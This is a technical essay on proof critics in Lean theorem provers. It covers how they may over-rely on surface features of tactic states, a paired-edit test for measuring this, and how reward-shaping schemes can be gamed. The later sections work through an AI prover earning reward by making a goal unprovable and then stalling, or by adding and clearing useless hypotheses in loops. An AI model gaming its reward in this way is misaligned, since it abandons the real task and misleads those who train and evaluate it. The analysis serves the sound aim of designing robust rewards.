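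Olejniczak and colleagues avoid retraining by spreading a prover's attempts over several versions of the problem. When they split 64 attempts across eight verified rewrites, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 68.8% of the test problems, two points more than with the original wording alone. A critic could similarly score several printings of a state and average the scores. With enough random renamings and reorderings, the average would hardly depend on which printing came first. But the critic would have to run once for each printing, which takes a lot of compute in a search that visits thousands of states. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that the critic makes on every printing. If it scores the state after `clear h` too highly under every choice of names, the average will be too high as well.

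## What happens to the score when hypotheses are added or cleared?

`clear h` and `clear hc` each remove one line from the original state. No published test seems to measure how a proof critic's score changes when a hypothesis is removed or added. Removing a hypothesis may make a provable goal unprovable, but it never makes an unprovable goal provable, because any proof that works without the hypothesis also works with it.

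### Proverbot9001's ordering of states

Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks*, built this fact into Proverbot9001, the Coq prover that *QEDCartographer* later improved on. Proverbot9001 has no critic. A model proposes tactics, and a depth-limited search tries the most likely ones first. The search abandons any state that is at least as hard as one it has already passed through.

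Goal A counts as at least as hard as goal B if both have the same conclusion and every hypothesis of A is also a hypothesis of B. State S counts as at least as hard as state T if, for every goal in T, S contains a goal that is at least as hard.

This rule blocks both deletions in the running example, because `clear hc` and `clear h` each keep the same conclusion and leave only one of the original hypotheses. It also blocks tactics that change nothing, since every state is at least as hard as itself. It allows `constructor` because that tactic changes the conclusion.

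The search can block both deletions without identifying which one is fatal. If a proof exists after `clear hc`, one exists before it, so blocking both can't in principle put a provable theorem out of reach. But the check still allows the `generalize` that loses p ≥ 0, because that step changes the conclusion. It also allows adding a useless hypothesis and, at least by the paper's formal definition of a hypothesis as a name paired with a proposition, renaming `h`.

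The filters for repeated states in *REAP* and Kripner and Straka's NanoProof let both deletions through. *Aristotle* does too, because it merges two states only when their conclusions, hypotheses and variable names all match. The critic in all three systems therefore has to score the resulting states.

A score for provability alone should never rise after a deletion, but the policy's chance of finding a proof can.

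### Why clearing clutter can help a real prover

Extra hypotheses can slow a tactic down. According to the mathlib3 documentation (for the Lean 3 version of Mathlib), `linarith` uses every comparison in the context unless the user restricts it to a list. Its variant for nonlinear problems, `nlinarith`, also adds the product of every pair of comparisons, according to the description in Mathlib's source code quoted by Aniva (2024). Ten comparisons make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the comparisons roughly quadruples the products. The search in *REAP* stops any tactic after 10 seconds, so clearing a few useless comparisons might let a slow `nlinarith` call finish in time, and a critic would then be right to raise the state's score.

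Irrelevant information can also distract a language model, although the clearest measurements come from ordinary maths problems, not Lean. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) cites GSM-IC, a 2023 set of school problems whose added irrelevant details substantially lowered the accuracy of models at the time. Later models had the same weakness. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a benchmark of problems for grades 6 to 8, adding two irrelevant details cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%, and the models often used those details in their reasoning.

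*Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed long irrelevant passages before olympiad problems. When the passage consisted of lemmas and proofs from other olympiad work, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.5% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.5% to 68.0%. Shakespeare lowered accuracy by almost exactly the same amount, and with either text the models wrote only about half as much reasoning as they did without it. The lemmas may have helped somewhat, but the paper didn't check. A long passage also adds far more clutter than one stray hypothesis, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a tactic state.

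*TheoremBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence from Lean about useful hypotheses. It takes earlier results that a theorem relies on and adds them to the theorem's statement as explicit hypotheses. This helped a DeepSeek prover and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B substantially, Kimina modestly and Goedel-Prover-SFT not at all. The correct change in a critic's score when such hypotheses are added therefore depends on the prover.

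A policy's performance also depends on which facts it sees beside the state. Reaper-1, for example, reads library facts that a separate neural model retrieves for each state. When Wang and colleagues replaced that model with each of two simpler rule-based selectors, without retraining Reaper-1, it solved 185 problems with one and 165 with the other, down from 195. The simpler selectors may also have missed facts that the proofs needed, so the drop doesn't measure distraction alone.

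### Telling a safe deletion from a fatal one

Lean gives little warning when deleting a hypothesis makes the goal unprovable. LeanSearch, a search site for Lean's libraries, describes `clear` as removing the given hypotheses, or failing if something still refers to them. At the start of the running example, `clear x` fails because the conclusion mentions `x`, but `clear h` succeeds because nothing refers to `h`.

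*The clear\* tactic* documents a more drastic Mathlib version of `clear`, which removes everything it can except the items the user lists. `clear * - h` removes `hc` and `c`, leaving 51 characters and a problem just as easy as before. `clear * - hc` leaves the same 42 characters as `clear h`, and the goal can no longer be proved.

Shared variables are a better cue than the number of hypotheses, which GamePad's simple classifier used as an input. Lean has an internal cleanup function that deletes hypotheses it classes as irrelevant. Lean's documentation defines a variable as relevant if it appears in the conclusion or something relevant depends on it, and a hypothesis as relevant if something relevant appears in it. In the running example, x and y appear in both the conclusion and `h`, so the function keeps `h`. It deletes `hc`, which contains only the variable c. A critic could learn to trace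 such links in the printed text, and in this example it would classify both hypotheses correctly.

But the links can make a useless hypothesis look relevant or a useful one look irrelevant. A hypothesis `hx : x ≤ 5` would count as relevant but wouldn't help at all. More seriously, suppose `h` were missing but the context contained both `0 ≤ c` and `c < 0`. The cleanup function would delete them both, even though they contradict each other and would therefore prove any conclusion, including the one about x and y.

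Lean users have run into the same difficulty. In *Tactic to clear unneeded hypotheses*, Bailey (2024) asked for a tactic that finds and removes hypotheses a proof doesn't need, such as an equation a = b when a appears nowhere else. Joachim Breitner pointed to the cleanup function. Mario Carneiro replied that even an equation like that may be useful, and that deleting certain equations can break a proof that a recursive definition terminates.

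No algorithm can always determine whether clearing a hypothesis is safe. If the goal is a statement G, adding G itself as a hypothesis, `hG : G`, makes the goal trivial. Clearing `hG` is then safe only if G has a proof without it. A critic that could always identify safe deletions could therefore decide whether any statement is provable, which no program can do for arithmetic in general.

In some cases it is easy to tell whether a hypothesis can be cleared. The counterexample x = 2 shows that `clear h` makes the goal unprovable, and the finished proof shows that `clear hc` is safe, because it doesn't use `hc`. (A proof that uses a hypothesis doesn't show that the hypothesis is necessary, since another proof might not need it.) But finding a counterexample or a proof requires search, and a critic that reads the state once and outputs a number has to estimate what that search would find.

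Successful proofs are bad training data for predicting whether a `clear` is safe, because every `clear` in them was safe. This could help explain why MPS-Prover's search accepts over-simplified conditions, although nobody has tested the connection.

Kripner and Straka remove many of these safe deletions from their training data. Before storing a proof, their system tries leaving out each tactic that isn't the last on its branch, and keeps the shorter proof if Lean still accepts it. In a representative run, this simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. It would remove `clear hc`, because `constructor` works without it. The training data then does less to teach the critic to favour deletions, but it also contains fewer states that differ from a good one only by clutter.

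### Padding a state with `have`

A prover can also add lines. Compare two tactics at the start of the running example:

```lean
have hp := sq_nonneg x   -- adds hp : 0 ≤ x ^ 2
have hp := sq_nonneg c   -- adds hp : 0 ≤ c ^ 2
```

Both resulting states have one goal, three hypotheses and 77 characters. The first new fact lets a plain `linarith` prove the right half of the theorem, while the second is true but doesn't help. A prover could keep adding facts like the second forever, such as that (c + 1)² and (c + 2)² are at least 0. Every state would be new, so a filter for repeated states would catch none of them.

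Neither fact affects whether the goal is provable, since a proof can always derive either one again later. Carneiro joked in Bailey's thread that any hypothesis from a `have` is clearly redundant. But a good lemma can determine whether a policy with a limited budget finds a proof.

Whether a critic rewards padding probably depends on which of two patterns dominates its training data. One is that facts often accumulate within a proof. If a prover states four facts with `have` and then closes the goal with `linarith`, the number of tactics left goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 while the number of added facts goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A critic could learn from such proofs that more hypotheses mean fewer tactics left, and so score the padded state too high.

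Across different theorems, the pattern may be the opposite, with harder problems having more hypotheses. Quarry's linear model learned to rate lemmas with larger contexts as harder. A critic that did the same would lower the score when the useful fact about x was added, as well as the useless one about c.

The printed state doesn't show which pattern applies, because a fact the prover has just proved looks the same as an assumption of the theorem. A critic that also reads the earlier tactics, as in *LeanProgress* and *Aristotle*, can use them to tell the two apart.

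A critic can rely too much on an added hypothesis whether its score rises or falls. Suppose a useless hypothesis distracts the policy and lowers its chance of completing the proof from 0.60 to 0.55. A critic whose score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 is then off by 0.15, and so is one whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

### How common useless facts are

Provers pad their proofs even when no critic rewards it. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes proofs full of redundant steps from provers trained by reinforcement learning with correctness as the only reward. In one extreme case, its method shortened a proof of a Putnam competition problem from 1,097 tokens to 76.

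*AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean project on statistical learning theory, found that unused `have` statements pile up during exploratory proof search, and includes a command for finding them. The clean-up has to run repeatedly because removing one unused fact can leave another unused, if only the first relied on it. A critic that treats a fact as useful just because a later line depends on it can therefore be wrong.

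In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) examined proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. He compared the size of each proof with its size after removing the intermediate claims and proving each one directly where the proof needs it. A claim saves space if the proof uses it several times, but only takes up space if the proof never uses it. In OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs were larger with their claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. AI-written proofs therefore probably expose a critic to more useless facts during training than Mathlib proofs do.

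*FormalMATH* (2025) examined 100 failed proofs from each of five provers, using a language model to classify the errors and human experts to correct the classifications. Redundant hypotheses appeared in 18% of the failures of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after supervised training, and in 34% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The category is loose (the main example moves existing hypotheses out of the context and back in), and the two versions may have failed on different problems. Still, the reward included no critic's score, so if a prover trained on such a score began adding redundant hypotheses, that alone wouldn't show that the critic caused it.

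The closest evidence on how a learned scorer treats padding comes from Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*. They inserted true but unnecessary steps into written solutions to school maths problems and recorded how often models that score individual steps would keep them:

| Model | Irrelevant steps kept | Duplicated steps kept | Original steps kept, beside irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
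| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 84% | 95% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 85% | 86% | 92% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 3% | 78% | 91% |

The smaller Qwen model kept irrelevant steps slightly more often than original ones. It was trained to judge correctness, and the added steps were correct, so keeping them was right by that standard. A progress critic has a different target, so it might do better. The results show only that these models fail to penalise padding, not that padding would raise a score.

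ReasonEval, which has a separate score for redundancy, rejected nearly all the irrelevant steps but kept most of the duplicates. In Lean, the duplicates would be easier to catch, because a program can detect `have h' := h` by comparing two printed lines. Comparing lines would not reveal that 0 ≤ c² is useless.

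## How can over-reliance be told apart from justified sensitivity?

Suppose a critic's score rises when a prover runs `clear hc`. The critic might be reacting to the shorter text, or it might be correctly predicting that the policy does better without the clutter. The score rises either way, so telling the two explanations apart requires running the policy both with and without `hc`. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a proof critic, but tests of related models use most of the methods it would need.

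### Difficulty depends on the prover

Huang and colleagues define the evaluator in GamePad's prediction task relative to a tactic predictor T, written P^T, because a good tactic predictor makes the same state easier to prove. The models they trained estimate difficulty only for the people who wrote the proofs.

In one of their toy problems, the right score for a goal depends on the prover. The problem has an operation ⊕ and two special elements, e and m, with the rules e ⊕ b = b and b ⊕ m = b. The goal is b ⊕ (e ⊕ m) = b. Removing e first leaves b ⊕ m = b, which is one step from the end. Removing m first leaves b ⊕ e = b, which neither rule can simplify. A prover that only simplifies is stuck there, but one that also uses the rules in reverse can finish in three steps, starting by turning e back into e ⊕ m.

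Even for one prover, the number of steps left is a poor guide to its chance of finishing. Huang and colleagues' learned rewriter chose the right next step 95% of the time on test states. If its mistakes were independent, it would finish 63% of nine-step proofs. But working alone, it finished 14 out of 50 (28%).

The way a problem is written can also affect a policy's chance of proving it. In the running example, `rw [pow_two x]` replaces x² in the conclusion with x · x. After `set p := x ^ 2`, the same tactic fails because there is no x² left to replace. The new problem is equivalent, but a policy that usually starts by expanding squares is less likely to prove it, so its critic should lower the score. For a policy that never expands squares, the score should perhaps stay the same or even rise.

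Olejniczak and colleagues call a prover success-invariant if it has the same chance of proving any two equivalent statements. None of the provers they tested was success-invariant. Rewriting a statement sometimes took a prover from failing every attempt to succeeding every time, so a critic that gave both versions the same score would be badly wrong about at least one. Yuan and colleagues suggest training that rewards consistency across equivalent formulations. Until such training works, a critic should not aim to give equivalent statements identical scores.

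### Running the policy on both versions

A paired-edit test would go like this:

1. Sample states from theorems that neither the critic nor the policy trained on.
2. Apply a single edit e to each state s, which gives e(s).
3. Have Lean certify that the two versions are equivalent, if they are.
4. Score both versions.
5. Run the policy several times from each version, with the same budget, and record how often it finishes the proof.
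6. Compare the change in the score with the change in the solve rate.

NanoProof would be a practical system to test because Kripner and Straka have released its weights, data and Lean interface. The sample of states could come from the 10% of Mathlib's files, with about 29,000 proof steps, that they kept out of its supervised training. It should also include states that the policy reaches in its own searches, since finished human proofs contain no dead ends.

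Certification needs only one new proof. When Lean accepts a tactic, it has already checked that proving the new state proves the old one, so only the converse remains. For `clear hc`, it looks like this:

```lean
example
    (old : ∀ x y c : ℝ, 0 ≤ c → x^2 + y^2 = 1 → x^2 ≤ 1 ∧ y^2 ≤ 1) :
    ∀ x y c : ℝ, x^2 + y^2 = 1 → x^2 ≤ 1 ∧ y^2 ≤ 1 := by
  intro x y c h
  exact old x y 0 le_rfl h
```

The assumption `old` is the original theorem, and the last line applies it with c = 0. No such proof exists for `clear h`, because it turns a true theorem into a false one. A change of printing options needs no certificate, since the term stays the same. Many other edits are reversible by construction. Olejniczak and colleagues generated rewrites from Mathlib lemmas that state an unconditional equation or equivalence, so a prover can undo any of these rewrites.

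However, the converse check can pass as harmless an edit that discards most of the work. Suppose a prover uses forty tactics to prove a lemma `hkey` and then clears it. The goal is still provable, so Lean would accept a converse proof that just repeats those forty tactics.

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in comparing formal translations of the same theorem. In Lean, "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" imply each other because Mathlib proves both. *SemantEq* therefore accepts a proof of equivalence only if it turns one statement into the other using only logical rearrangement, rewriting with the library's equations and equivalences, changes of variables, and weakening. None of these steps proves anything new. On 100 non-equivalent pairs assembled to test such checks, the earlier checker BEq+ accepted 54 and *SemantEq* accepted none. A rule this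 strict might reject `clear hc`, whose certificate needs the fact that 0 ≤ 0, so a test of critics would probably have to allow a short list of trivial facts.

The certificate isn't used in the final calculation, but it helps to interpret the result. If the solve rate drops to zero after an edit, the certificate shows that the edited problem is still equivalent to the original and has only become harder for this policy.

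### From scores to an excess

Most critics don't output a solve probability. Kripner and Straka's predicts the depth of the remaining proof, by averaging over bins according to their predicted probabilities. A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability either. In VERITAS, by Acharya and colleagues, the starting state of every theorem has the value 0.5, however hard the theorem is. (VERITAS also scores all new states in a single call. A test should score the two versions separately, so that seeing one can't affect the score of the other.)

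To calibrate a critic, a tester can run the policy from a separate set of unedited states and record how often it succeeds at each raw score. A curve fitted to these results converts any raw score into a solve probability V. The set must exclude edited states because, if an edit raised scores without helping the policy, a curve fitted to them would correct for the inflated scores and hide the critic's error.

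With V from the critic and the solve rate p from the runs, the calculation is:

score change = mean of [V(e(s)) − V(s)]

solve-rate change = mean of [p(e(s)) − p(s)]

excess = score change − solve-rate change

Take an invented example. A critic predicts on average that 4.1 tactics remain before an edit and 3.2 after it, and calibration turns these into solve probabilities of 0.42 and 0.55. The policy's actual solve rate goes from 0.40 to 0.41. The excess is

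(0.55 − 0.42) − (0.41 − 0.40) = 0.12.

The edit did help the policy, but the score rose thirteen times as much as it should have. The critic's score was already 0.02 too high before the edit, but that error cancels out when the earlier score is subtracted from the later one.

An average excess near zero doesn't rule out over-reliance, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If shorter names raise the score by 0.2 too much in algebra and lower it by 0.2 too much in geometry, the mean might be zero. Calculating the excess separately for different kinds of theorem can reveal such errors.

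### Why the uncertainty is over theorems

Huang and colleagues point out that predictions for states from the same lemma are not independent, and the same applies to the excess. Ten states from one proof share most of their hypotheses and notation, so a critic that misjudges one will often misjudge the others.

Suppose the 0.12 came from 20 theorems with 10 states each, the excess had a standard deviation of 0.4 between states, and states from the same theorem had a correlation of 0.5 (all invented numbers). Treating the 200 states as independent gives a standard error of 0.4/√200, or 0.028, and a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.18. But the correlation multiplies the standard error by

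√(1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 2.35,

which widens the interval to about −0.01 to 0.25. It now includes zero, so the experiment hasn't shown any excess at all. A simple way to get this right is to average the excess within each theorem first, and then calculate the standard error from the 20 averages.

Sampling one state from each of 200 theorems would justify the narrower interval with the same number of runs, which is 3,200 at eight runs per version. The small provers in Olejniczak and colleagues' main experiments write a whole proof at once and take about a second per attempt on one GPU, so generating the proofs would take roughly an hour. A prover with a critic usually searches, which takes far more compute. NanoProof's final evaluation, for example, allowed up to 512 search iterations per attempt.

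### Controls

An edit often changes several features at once. `clear hc` removes ten characters and also one hypothesis, so a critic's response to it could be due to either change. Comparing two other edits can help separate them. Renaming `h` to an eleven-letter name lengthens the original state from 63 characters to 73 and keeps the two hypotheses, while running `have ha : 0 ≤ 1 := by norm_num` also gives 73 characters but adds a third hypothesis. Length is the likely cause if the excess is the same for both edits, and the extra hypothesis is the likely cause if the excess appears only for the second.

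Another control is to fit a simple model that predicts the policy's success from length, goal count and hypothesis count alone, as Huang and colleagues did with the classifier that beat constant guessing by about four points. If the critic predicts success no better than this model, there is no evidence that it uses anything else. Agreement between the two doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because short states tend to be closer to the end of the proof, and an accurate critic would often agree with a rule based on length.

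Matched states remove that correlation. They are pairs from the same theorem with equal goal counts and nearly equal lengths, but different solve rates. Adding either 0 ≤ x² or 0 ≤ c² to the running example produces the two states of such a pair, since the counts are identical and only the first fact is useful. A critic that relied only on these counts would pick the better state half the time. Doing well on ordinary pairs but scoring close to 50% on matched ones would suggest that a critic depends on the counts. The two sets of pairs should have similar gaps in solve rate, though. Otherwise the critic may score lower only because the matched pairs are harder to tell apart.

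A good critic's score should fall when an edit loses information. `clear h` is the obvious example, but a critic that simply scored longer states higher would also lower its score, because the edit shortens the state. Olejniczak and colleagues give an example of a tactic that turns x > 1 into x > 0. This loses information without changing the length, the number of hypotheses or the notation, so a critic that relied only on those features couldn't respond to it. If the theorem needs x > 1, a fall in the score would be much better evidence that the critic uses the mathematics.

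The results are most informative together:

| Excess on display edits | Accuracy on matched states | Score after lossy edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Well above 50% | Falls | No sign of over-reliance on the features tested |
| Clear | Well above 50% | Falls | The critic uses the mathematics, with a surface bias on top |
| Clear | Near 50% | Rises or stays put | The score mostly follows surface features |
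| Near zero | Near 50% | Stays put | The critic is insensitive |

A critic that gave every state the same score would produce the last row, provided the display edits didn't affect the policy, so stability under harmless edits is not enough. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), for example, models that score steps of ordinary written reasoning barely reacted to style changes but gave high scores to many corrupted solutions.

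If a display edit lowers the solve rate but the critic's score doesn't change, the excess is positive even though the critic hasn't responded to the edit. In this case the critic is insensitive to a real change in difficulty, so studies need to report the change in score and the change in solve rate as well as the difference between them.

### Paired tests of other models

The lossy edits resemble the contrast sets that Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed for language and vision tasks in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set consists of small changes to a test example that usually change the correct answer. In one example, a caption correctly states that one of a pair of photographs shows two chow dogs of similar colour and pose facing each other. Changing "two" to "three" makes the caption false and leaves almost everything else the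 same. A model that learned a shortcut from the wording will tend to give the old answer. Models' accuracy was up to 25% lower on contrast sets than on the original tests.

Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct one. The paired-edit test needs both edits that change the correct answer and edits that preserve it, but testers shouldn't keep only the display edits that fool a particular critic. If they did, the average excess would be a poor guide to ordinary use. Gardner and colleagues likewise advise experts to write contrast sets without a model in the loop.

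They also define a strict measure, contrast consistency, which counts a model as correct only if it gets every example in a set right. For a critic, that could mean scoring the original state above all of its lossy versions. They warn that a contrast set can expose a model's errors but can't show that the model is right, because no set covers every nearby input. The same limit applies to tests of critics.

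In natural-language tasks, changes that alter the correct answer are hard to automate because checking them usually takes a model that can already do the task. Lean makes this easier because it can check a counterexample, such as x = 2 for the state after `clear h`. The critic's score can also be compared with the policy's solve rate.

Tests of reward models, which score a language model's answers, lack such a number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) adds extra spaces around punctuation, or a random username, to a user's request and checks whether the reward model still prefers the same answer. This is reasonable when the change clearly shouldn't matter, but whether a change to a proof state matters depends on the policy.

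*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a training method that aims for sensitivity to real changes in quality and stability under irrelevant ones, as the two kinds of edit here do. Crome uses a language model to rewrite answers, for instance to make one specific quality worse, and allows other things to change along with it.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reduces that problem by rewriting each text twice, first to change only the attribute being tested and then to restore it, and comparing the scores of the two rewrites. Simply comparing the average scores of texts with and without the attribute is misleading, because if negative reviews also contain more typos, the comparison measures the effect of typos too. A second rewrite is necessary because language models tend to correct typos as they rewrite. Both rewrites have their typos corrected,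 so that effect cancels. This works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they add to the score independently of everything else.

Lean edits are more precise, but they can have side effects too. Suppose a script renames `hc` to `hpos` by running `revert hc` and then `intro hpos`. This also moves the hypothesis below `h`. Running `revert hpos` and then `intro hc` restores the name but keeps the new position, so the two edited states differ only in the name.

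Reber and colleagues also point out that adding an attribute to texts that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it. A test of critics should therefore report the effect of adding useless hypotheses separately from the effect of clearing them, since a prover under training could exploit either one.

### Where the test can mislead

When a state is too hard for the policy to solve in either version, both measured solve rates are zero, and any rise in the score counts as excess. That is correct if the true rate is also zero, but 64 failures in 64 attempts are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it.

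Leaving out the states that the policy never solved causes a subtler problem. Suppose the true solve rate is 0.10 both before and after an edit, and the policy gets eight runs on each version. It solves the original at least once for 57% of the states. For those states, its average solve rate is 0.10/0.57, or about 0.18, on the original but still 0.10 on the edited version. The edit therefore appears to lower the solve rate by 0.08, and the excess comes out 0.08 too high. Using a separate batch of runs to choose the states avoids this.

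*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) similarly uses only cases where the reward model was right at the start, and searches for rewordings that reverse its preference, with up to 15 rounds of rewriting. This is a good way to find failures, but it can't detect changes from wrong to right, so the reversal rate doesn't measure the average effect of rewording.

Edits can also take the critic outside its training data. With `pp.notation` off, a state looks unlike anything in most training sets, and a strange score might only reflect that. Such a result matters little if the policy can't change printing options, so tactics that the policy often proposes make better test edits. The opposite problem occurs when the edits were part of training. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof on randomly renamed and reordered hypotheses, so a stable score under renaming would be no reason to expect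 stability under `clear`.

NanoProof also uses a single network as both policy and critic. If clutter affects both by the same amount, the excess is zero, and the critic's predictions are correct for its own policy. They could still be wrong for the next version of that policy or for a different one, so the test has to be repeated when the policy changes.

Critics that read earlier tactics raise a different problem, because the tactic that edits the state also becomes part of the input. After `clear hc`, the version of LeanProgress that George and colleagues trained with tactic history receives a shorter state and a history that is one tactic longer and contains the word `clear`. Any of these changes could alter its prediction. Running `skip`, which does nothing, lengthens the history without changing the state, so it measures part of the history's effect. Pairing the edited state with the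 old history isolates the effect of the state, but no real search would produce that combination. A cleaner option is to turn the original and edited states into new theorems and score both with empty histories, although this tests the critic only at the start of a proof.

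## How could a prover earn critic reward without getting closer to a proof?

How much a policy can gain from purely superficial changes to the tactic state depends on how training converts the critic's scores into shaping reward.

Write Φ(s) for the critic's score of state s. The table uses invented scores for the running example, from a critic that prefers shorter text:

| State | Characters | Φ | Provable? |
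|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 63 | 0.50 | Yes |
| After `constructor` | 121 | 0.40 | Yes |
| After the first `linarith` | 61 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Start, then `clear hc` | 53 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Start, then `generalize x ^ 2 = p at h ⊢` | 60 | 0.55 | No |
| Start, then `exfalso` | 47 | 0.65 | No |
| Start, then `clear h` | 42 | 0.70 | No |
| Start, plus a useless fact of 140 characters | 203 | 0.30 | Yes |

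The tactic `exfalso` replaces the conclusion with "False", which is useful when the hypotheses contradict each other. Here x = 1, y = 0 and c = 0 satisfy both hypotheses, so the new goal has no proof.

Suppose an attempt can use up to 20 tactics, a finished proof has Φ = 1, and completing a proof adds a reward of 1 to any reward from the critic's score.

### Paying the score at every step

The simplest scheme rewards the prover with Φ of the new state after each tactic. The correct proof then earns 0.40 + 0.52 + 1.00 from the critic and 1 for the proof, for a total of 2.92. A prover that runs `clear h` and then runs `skip`, which does nothing, 19 times receives 0.70 after each of the 20 tactics, for a total of 14.

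A prover that knows the proof could run `clear hc`, wait, and finish in the last three steps. If the scores of the proof's own states stay the same, it earns 17 × 0.60 + 2.92 = 13.12, still less than 14. With these scores, ruining the proof earns more reward than completing it whenever the limit is 12 tactics or more.

Averaging the scores removes the reward for waiting. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes such a method for written reasoning, with a reward that combines the average score of the steps with the correctness of the answer. The correct proof averages 0.64 and the attempt with `clear h` averages 0.70, so the correct proof earns more only if the reward for correctness outweighs that difference. Among failed attempts, the one with the highest average score still earns the most.

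In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) gave agents the score as a reward at every step of long computing tasks. Their Φ comes from a program that compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results, so it should be much harder to fool than a learned critic. Even so, more of the agents ran out of room before submitting their work, and their runs got longer. The average score was 0.29, the same as with the reward that Hu and colleagues recommend, but the average for the best of five attempts was 0.35 instead of 0.40. The training credited each step only with its immediate reward, so the agents weren't learning to maximise the total, and the experiment tests the argument above only loosely.

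### Paying only for increases

The reward could instead be max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), where s′ is the state after the tactic. Waiting then earns nothing, and `clear h` earns 0.20 once. But this reward doesn't penalize a drop in the score, so a prover can lower the score and then earn reward for restoring it.

In the example, the prover adds the useless 140-character fact, and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.30. It then clears that fact and earns 0.20. Ten rounds of adding and clearing use up the 20 tactics and earn 2.0, while the direct proof earns 0.12 + 0.48 + 1, or 1.60. Eight rounds followed by the proof earn 3.20. A longer useless fact would probably earn more.

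NanoProof's filter for repeated goals would block this exact loop, but a prover could get around it by leaving one short new fact behind each round.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move loses 1 point and a move in the right direction earns 3, so moving forward gains 2 points overall and moving back loses 1. Repeating this for long enough earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

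The goal-count bonus that Ji and colleagues tested also rewards a drop in the number of open goals without penalizing a rise, so a prover could earn more by splitting a goal and closing the subgoals than by closing it directly.

### Paying the difference

The remedy is to charge for drops at the same rate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed a shaping reward of the form

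F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1, and a reward t steps later is worth γᵗ as much. The scheme is called potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. In Klassen's example, the bicycle now gains 2 going forward and loses 4 coming back.

For an attempt with three tactics, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)).

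The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an attempt with T tactics, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting score Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a theorem, so only the final state and the number of tactics can change an attempt's total reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive reward, but the loop as a whole can't produce a net gain.

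Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other added reward may change them. Adding the critic's score itself as a reward, or rewarding only increases in it, carries that risk.

### What happens when time runs out

The final term γᵀΦ(s_T) is a problem in proof search because most attempts hit a limit and stop in a state that still has open goals and a critic score. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the sum above for attempts of finite length and shows that the last term can change which policy is best. In his counterexample, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first gives 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ, so the ending with no reward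 gives the larger total whenever γ is above about 0.1.

Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve this, since the states just before the two endings can differ in the same way. Grześ solves it by setting Φ to zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a timeout. The same state keeps its usual score in any attempt that continues past it.

The table compares the four resulting totals, with γ = 1. "Wait" means running `skip` until the limit.

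| Attempt | Score at every step | Increases only | Difference, last score kept | Difference, zero at every ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 2.92 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| `constructor`, then wait | 8.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| `clear hc`, then wait | 12.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| `generalize`, then wait | 11.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| `exfalso`, then wait | 13.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.50 |
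| `clear h`, then wait | 14.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Add and clear the long fact ten times | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

In the last column, every failure has a total reward of −0.50, however the tactic state looks. The prover still gains 0.20 when it runs `clear h`, but the timeout then subtracts 0.70.

If a timed-out attempt keeps its last score, the policy earns reward for how the final state looks. The correct proof still earns the most, so a prover that is certain to find it gains nothing by running `clear h`. But suppose a less capable prover finds the proof with probability p and otherwise gets stuck after `constructor`. Trying earns it 1.50p − 0.10(1 − p) on average. On theorems hard enough that p is below about 19%, this is less than the 0.20 it would earn by ruining the goal with `clear h`.

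A reward scheme can be described as potential-based shaping and still include the final score in its total reward. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does this for written reasoning. It sets the question's potential to zero, so the total shaping reward equals the learned score of the final response. By Grześ's derivation, such a reward can change which policy is best.

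### Why anyone would keep the last score

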